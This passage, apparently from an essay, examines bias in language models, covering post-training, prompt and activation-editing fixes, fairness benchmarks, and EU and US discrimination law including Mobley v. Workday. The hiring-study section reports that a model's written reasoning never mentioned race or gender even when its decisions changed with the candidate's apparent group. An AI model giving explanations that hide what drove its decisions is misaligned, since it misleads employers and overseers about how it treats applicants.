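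GPT-2 and GPT-3 expressed slightly more positive sentiment about men, by 0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more positive about women, by 0.31 to 0.57. Wyer and colleagues call this over-correction and deny that it is an improvement, because other measures got worse for women at the same time. They are right that a warm tone can accompany poor treatment, as it did in the care summaries that Rickman studied. But one of the other measures they cite, the score for portraying women as less credible, barely changed between GPT-2 (0.495) and GPT-4 (0.506), and was lower for GPT-5 without the instruction (0.215). They also consider the scoring tool unreliable on this material. Over-correction seems a fair word for the sentiment scores if it means that a gap favouring men became a larger one favouring women, much as in the 2026 hiring audits.

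Post-training may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI also altered its training data, model size and output filters between generations. The closest to a direct test is a comparison of two GPT-3 models. OpenAI trained the first on sample answers, and the second on both sample answers and human ratings. The gap in REGARD scores was 77% smaller in the second model. This suggests genuine improvement, but it is only one comparison.

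### Asking a model to be fair

The simplest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. In Anthropic's 2023 tests of hypothetical decisions, telling the model not to consider race or gender removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions are less reliable when the prompt includes realistic details. They gave models real résumés under different names, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. When they added the name, location and public culture statement of a real company, Meta, Mistral Small's gap grew from about 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to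 9 points in the same direction.

The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's statement. They disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group. An employer who read the explanations would have seen no sign that group affected the decisions.

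Gerszberg and colleagues tried two prompts on older models, one asking for fair and unbiased evaluation and one asking for reasons. Neither reliably reduced the gender gaps, though both worked better on pay than on hiring. As a side effect, asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Editing what a model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tested a method that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. At each layer, a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat the list as a point in space, and a concept such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. The method finds this direction and moves every applicant to the same position along it:

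1. Run the model on invented texts that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. While the model reads a real application, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

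The product v · u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. If texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit subtracts 0.8 for a résumé whose activation measures 3.8 and adds 0.9 for one that measures 2.1, so both end up at 3. It doesn't change the parts of the activation perpendicular to the direction. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text. They used the midpoint because a simpler version, setting the value to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

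The edit reduced the hiring gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them, including the one where Mistral's gap had reached 11 points. It also worked when the only clue was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Morehouse, even though the researchers had found the direction using other kinds of clue. That is useful because deleting names from résumés wouldn't hide the college.

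The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2, but by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. It also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a closed model such as GPT-4o would need OpenAI to make the edit. The tests covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. All the résumés came from information technology, and the tests usually included no detailed job description.

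In these tests, the edit removed an advantage that Black and female candidates had. This is the right result on the equal-treatment view. It would be less welcome on the structural view if the résumés already reflected earlier discrimination, because removing the advantage could then increase these candidates' total disadvantage.

### When ignoring groups is the mistake

All the corrections discussed so far assume that a model should treat groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. In their examples, Claude claimed that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring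 group differences.

Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it doesn't. One question asks which groups a synagogue may restrict its search to when it hires an executive director. The answer is Reform Jews, because American law makes an exception for religious employers. If a model picks the right group A times in the first half, and wrongly picks some group W times in the second, its two scores are:

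Difference awareness = A ÷ 1,000

Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W)

Both scores are needed. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on the first. A model that always distinguishes between them, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first but only 0.5 on the second (1,000 ÷ 2,000).

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two standard fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on tests of difference and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was after being prompted to be fair.

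That last result should worry people with any of the three views, since nobody benefits from a false statement about who works where. But only four of the eight parts are about facts. The other four depend on values, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge people may dispute. In one, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts, and the answer counted as correct is "Black Americans." Someone who holds the equal-treatment view would answer "neither" and lose a mark for a political opinion. A low score on those parts shows disagreement with Wang and colleagues, which may or may not be a defect.

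In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on the same four value-based parts. They suspected that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. So they had each model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

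The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Group membership should have mattered in half the questions, but on the affirmative action part, eight of the ten models said it mattered in more than 96% of cases. On the cultural appropriation part, Kimi said it mattered in 0.05% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had moved from the second step to the first. Difference awareness also doesn't penalize a model for seeing differences everywhere, so on its own it is a poor measure of a method that encourages models to see them. On two of the four parts, giving the models the wrong answer to the first step barely changed their final answers. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which may not reflect what they would do in a conversation.

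This suggests another way to interpret GPT-5's unequal refusals. One of the value-based parts is built on the assumption that a statement is more harmful if it fits an existing stereotype. By that standard, a model that is more careful with "Why are women so" than with "Why are men so" is showing difference awareness rather than disguising harm.

### Flattened groups

A model can also give too much weight to group membership. Some researchers and companies now ask models to answer surveys in place of people, with prompts such as "you are a woman". *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 Americans, covering 16 identities and four models from 2023. It found misportrayal, where the model's answers sound like an outsider's idea of the group, and flattening, where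 they vary less than those of the group's actual members.

Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might imagine that blind people think about immigration policy this way. When the question was about life as a member of the group, the answers given as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people, who may seldom write about being white.

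Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute misportrayal to training text that rarely identifies its author, so that much of the text about blind people comes from people who can see. This is plausible, but their explanation of flattening is less so. They say that pre-training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, which drives out minority opinions within a group. But pre-training penalizes a model for being overconfident. If 60% of a group holds one opinion and 40% another, a model that predicts a 60–40 split has an average loss of 0.67, which is better than the 1.85 for a model that predicts 99–1. A well-trained model should therefore reproduce the split. The narrowing may come from post-training, which all four models had gone through, or from settings that favour the likeliest words. If post-training contributes, flattening is partly a side effect of a correction.

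Two simple changes helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. Prompting the model with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black men. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, made answers more varied, but random variation isn't the same as the variety of opinions people hold.

### Matching the correction to the harm

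Post-training and guardrails are reasonable tools against threats, slurs and sexual violence, because the harm is visible in each output. Filters can help too, but to check what else would be lost, developers should first compare what share of all the text about each group would be removed.

The prompt alone isn't a reliable way to prevent direct discrimination in hiring, so an employer could remove names and have the model's developer edit its activations to deal with subtler clues. The same edit might have helped with Kelly's letter, but researchers have tested it on yes-or-no decisions, not letters. The edit would be a bad idea for medical notes, where a patient's sex can change the diagnosis, and it would do nothing about a neutral rule like Duke Power's.

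Stereotypes that emerge only across many stories are harder to correct, because a guardrail that checks one story at a time finds nothing to block. A developer could make the model vary characters' identities when the user doesn't specify them, but the model may also vary them where it shouldn't, as Google's Gemini did in 2024 when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Models often lack the contextual awareness to recognize when history or the user's request has already settled a character's identity. Wang and colleagues recommend sometimes leaving the choice to the user. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so when someone enters "o bir doktor", Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Showing both versions also avoids the charge that hidden corrections deceive users. Offering a choice works well for a sentence with two possible translations,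 but few people would want to approve every character in a story.

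## Who is responsible when no single output is unlawful?

A discrimination claim usually needs an identifiable victim, a decision that the law covers, such as hiring or lending, and someone to hold responsible. Kelly's case could meet all three requirements, because she applied for a job, an employer turned her down, and her manager sent the letter. The thousands of stories with male generals involve no such victim or decision, and each user asked for only one story.

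### What European law covers

EU law defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, which is close to the economists' definition. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. Neither requires intent, so a claim about a language model's output doesn't have to prove it. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) examines how far these rules cover generated text.

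The EU's highest court has sometimes found discrimination without an identifiable victim. In the *Feryn* case, a company director said publicly that the firm would not recruit immigrants. In a later case, a lawyer said on the radio that he would not hire gay people, at a time when his firm wasn't hiring anyone. The court treated both statements as potential direct discrimination because they could deter people from applying. Such a statement must be public, have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, and at least be perceived by the affected group as decisive for hiring.

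Suppose a chatbot tells a user that gay people shouldn't be hired. Hacker and colleagues think the publicity condition is the easiest to meet, since a user who gets this answer can assume that other users get it too. But a remark by a general-purpose chatbot has no link to any employer's policy, so it would usually fail the test. They also consider treating the whole system as a neutral practice and judging its overall effect, much as a court might judge a nightclub by what its bouncers do. The claimant would still have to show a disadvantage that the law recognizes.

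Hacker and colleagues see harassment as a better fit. It means unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. Germany's highest labour court once decided that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet did not meet this definition because it affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues reply that a chatbot offers only conversation, and that a model which makes a harassing remark once will probably make it again. They want courts to presume repetition unless the company proves that the remark was a one-off. This is sensible because the company, unlike the user, has the records.

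However, the harassment argument depends on the chatbot being a service offered to the public, and the EU's rules on services cover only sex and ethnic origin. Outside work, protection against discrimination by religion or sexual orientation depends on national law, as stated in a footnote in the same chapter. Germany has such a law, but EU law alone wouldn't cover the remark about gay people.

Distributional stereotyping is even harder to address legally. If nearly every chief executive a model describes is a white man, the output may influence later hiring, but the link is usually too weak to prove, and the text isn't hostile enough to be harassment. Two German cases show how much depends on finding a specific disadvantage. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice found that a woman had suffered no disadvantage from bank forms that used the masculine word for "customer". In 2021, a Frankfurt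 court ruled against the railway company Deutsche Bahn, whose website made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", so a non-binary customer had to deny their identity to use it. Someone who reads a model's story about a male general faces no such requirement.

Poverty isn't a protected characteristic in these EU rules either. A model that portrayed poor tenants as irresponsible could hurt Sandy's chances of finding a flat and still comply with the rules, unless she could show that the portrayal particularly affected a protected group.

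Hacker and colleagues would widen the law to recognize intangible harm. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, because separation itself made Black children feel inferior. They say they aren't equating the two harms. The comparison shows that courts can recognize an injury that is hard to measure, but in *Brown* the state compelled segregation, and the Court had a definite rule to strike down.

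A court would also need a standard for who should appear in the stories, and a judge who chose one would settle much of the dispute between the structural and accuracy views. Hacker and colleagues accept that the law can't punish every slight misrepresentation, but they think developers could reasonably do more than they do now.

### Who would have to pay

Once a court finds unlawful discrimination, EU law usually places liability on the deployer, the organization that uses the model. The deployer can't avoid liability by blaming the model or proving that it took care. Hacker and colleagues want developers to be liable too, because they often caused the bias and profit from the model's use. Under their proposal, a victim could recover the full amount from either company, and the two would then divide the cost.

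Joint liability would prevent a developer and a deployer from defeating a valid claim by blaming each other. It would not address the stories, because it divides responsibility only for something that is already unlawful.

Kelly might have a good claim in Europe if her employer used a model that wrote her a weaker reference because she was a woman, but she would have trouble finding evidence. EU law moves the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Kelly has only one letter, and nothing in it is insulting, so she would have to know what the model would have written for Joseph.

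### Duties before anyone complains

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on certain "high-risk" uses of AI before anyone is harmed. These uses include software that sorts CVs and systems that score people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers of these systems will have to look for bias in their training data and reduce it.

Those duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

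Even then, the bias rules could apply to a model when it ranks CVs but not when it writes a bedtime story. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but Hacker and colleagues point out that none explicitly requires developers to make their models less biased. Developers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic risks", which regulators could interpret to include discrimination.

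Hacker and colleagues also had some hope for a proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people claim compensation for violations of their rights. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules don't replace it, because discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability under them.

The effectiveness of a duty to test for bias also depends on the quality of the test. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a discriminatory system could pass common tests and go into use. For example, an employer that tested only for differences in tone could have approved the Gemma summaries that left out women's health problems.

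### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has covered unintended discrimination since *Griggs*, and Congress wrote the rule into the employment statute in 1991. An applicant must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less disparity.

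The rule suits screening software well because nobody has to prove what the software or its makers intended, but it is less suited to reference letters. If an employer relies on references that hundreds of different managers wrote with ChatGPT, the practice that caused the gap is not the employer's. Kelly could still challenge the employer's reliance on references, but the employer would probably say that references are useful.

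In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact enforcement and called for ending such liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then closed its remaining disparate-impact cases. But the order couldn't repeal that law, so workers and applicants can still sue under it, and states can enforce their own.

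Private suits are a poor substitute for some of what the agencies did. An agency can demand a company's records before any applicant suspects a problem. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include most schools and hospitals. If a hospital's summaries unintentionally disadvantaged Black patients, there might be no one left to enforce that law against the hospital.

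### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private suit over AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, rather than the employers that used it. According to HCAMag's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026), he had received more than 100 rejections from companies that used the software, often within minutes of applying.

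Workday could be liable only if discrimination law applied to a software vendor. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that it acted as the employers' agent. That argument rests on the allegation that Workday did screening that employers would otherwise have done themselves. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination at that stage, which made disparate impact central to the case. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theories a year before the executive order.

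In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a "low bar". In her latest ruling on the claims, on June 22, 2026, she held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in work history, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

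No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The company says its software uses only qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Using only qualifications would not be a complete defence to a disparate impact claim, since Duke Power's diploma rule also used only qualifications.

The current dispute is whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings from November 10, 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of them. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions". Each customer chooses whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, so Workday argues that a court would have to examine the jobs one by one.

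Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to assume that AI caused any particular rejection. It is weak evidence about disparate impact, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The applicants need to show that older people fared worse where the features were on, which may be difficult. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data the applicants obtained contains no ages, and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

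In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions separately. Software that screens people for many employers could be the common practice missing in that case. If Workday is right that each employer's configuration makes the software a different practice, applicants would have to sue separately, and a small bias visible only across thousands of decisions would become almost impossible to prove. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

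The case concerns software that matches and ranks applicants, not generated text. If Mobley wins, the result could plausibly extend to a chatbot that an employer uses to match and rank applicants. Extending it to the developer of a chatbot that wrote a letter for Kelly's manager would be a much bigger step, because that developer wasn't screening anyone on an employer's behalf.

### Colorado's two laws

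In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. It covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It could have applied to generated text about a person if someone used that text as a basis for such a decision, but it would not have covered the stories.

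Lawmakers delayed the law's start date to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, arguing mainly that it violated free speech by pressing developers to change their models' output. The Justice Department joined the suit on equal-treatment grounds, objecting in part to an exception for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that, with this exception, the law allowed discrimination in one direction while forbidding it in the other.

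In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Colorado repealed it and passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027. The two laws differ most in what companies have to do before anyone complains:

| | 2024 law (never took effect) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Removed |
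| Telling people that a system is involved in an important decision | Required | Required |
| Explanation, correction of data and human review after a bad outcome | Required | Required |
| Information from developers to deployers | Required | Required |

Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so an employer in Colorado can't use a model to do what it couldn't lawfully do itself. The remaining duties also help someone who lost a job because a system misread a date on a résumé, but they help people challenge only one decision at a time. A woman who asks for human review of her rejection won't learn that the model rejects slightly more women than men. The reasonable-care duty gave companies a legal reason to look for such patterns, even if no applicant had complained.

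### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argues that looking for a culprit is the right approach to ordinary wrongs but the wrong one for structural injustice. Liability is backward-looking and applies only to whoever caused a harm. Under her forward-looking "social connection model", people who take part in the processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to change those processes, even if they did nothing blameworthy, and they usually have to do so together.

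Shared responsibility can be unequal. Young suggests considering how much power people have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how well placed they are to act with others. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops, where a shopper, a brand and a factory owner all take part but can do very different things.

Suppose a software company builds a tool for writing reference letters on OpenAI's model, and Kelly's manager uses it. Of the three, OpenAI has the most power, because one change to its model could improve the letters in every product that uses it. It can also generate thousands of letters with swapped names, which is the only practical way to detect a small difference between names.

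The software company, as the deployer, can test the letters its own instructions produce, or switch to another model if the first does badly. It could also have the model write each letter about "the candidate" and insert the name and pronouns afterwards. This would keep Kelly's name from influencing the text, though it wouldn't remove clues in the rest of what her manager typed.

The manager can do less, because he sees one letter at a time and, like the students in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, probably won't notice a bias. But he knows Kelly's work, so he can replace "great to work with" with something she achieved, and compare the letter with the last one he sent for a man. If many other firms also buy the tool, his firm could join them in refusing to renew their contracts unless the tool is audited.

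Young's account also gives some responsibility to Joseph, who benefits from the difference, and to Kelly, who has the strongest interest in ending it, without blaming either of them. Sweatshop workers, for example, often know most about what has to change, and they have organized to change it. Kelly would find it harder to organize, because she doesn't know that the letter hurt her or who else got one like it. Joseph could support a fix without accepting a worse letter himself, so a supporter of the equal-treatment view needn't object to asking him to do so.

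One objection is that responsibility shared this widely can leave nobody answerable. OpenAI can say that the software company wrote the instructions, the software company can say that it didn't train the model, and the manager can say that he had no way of knowing. Each of them would be partly right. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly objects that people can put off a forward-looking responsibility indefinitely if they incur no guilt for failing to act on it. Young's answer is that we can still criticize people who do too little, though a company can withstand a lot of criticism.

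It would be better to turn part of the shared responsibility into a specific duty. If OpenAI has to test generated letters by a certain date and doesn't, it is at fault in the ordinary sense, and nobody has to show that a particular sentence lost someone a job. Colorado's 2024 law set duties of this kind for developers and deployers, although "reasonable care" left much of what they had to do undefined. Young meant her model to supplement liability, so Kelly could still sue.

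German law offers another way to settle who is responsible. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete suggestions violated someone's rights. A similar rule for letters could treat a published audit showing a gap as notice to the developer, who would then have a fixed period to close the gap or explain why the audit was wrong.

Supporters of all three views could accept this for letters, but there is no similar agreement about stories. A legal duty to balance the characters would require a government to decide what balance is right. A duty to publish who appears in which roles would leave much less for the government to decide. It would give parents and publishers information they can't get from a single story, and they could then choose another model or ask for a general who is a woman. It would also fit the FTC's preference for disclosure.
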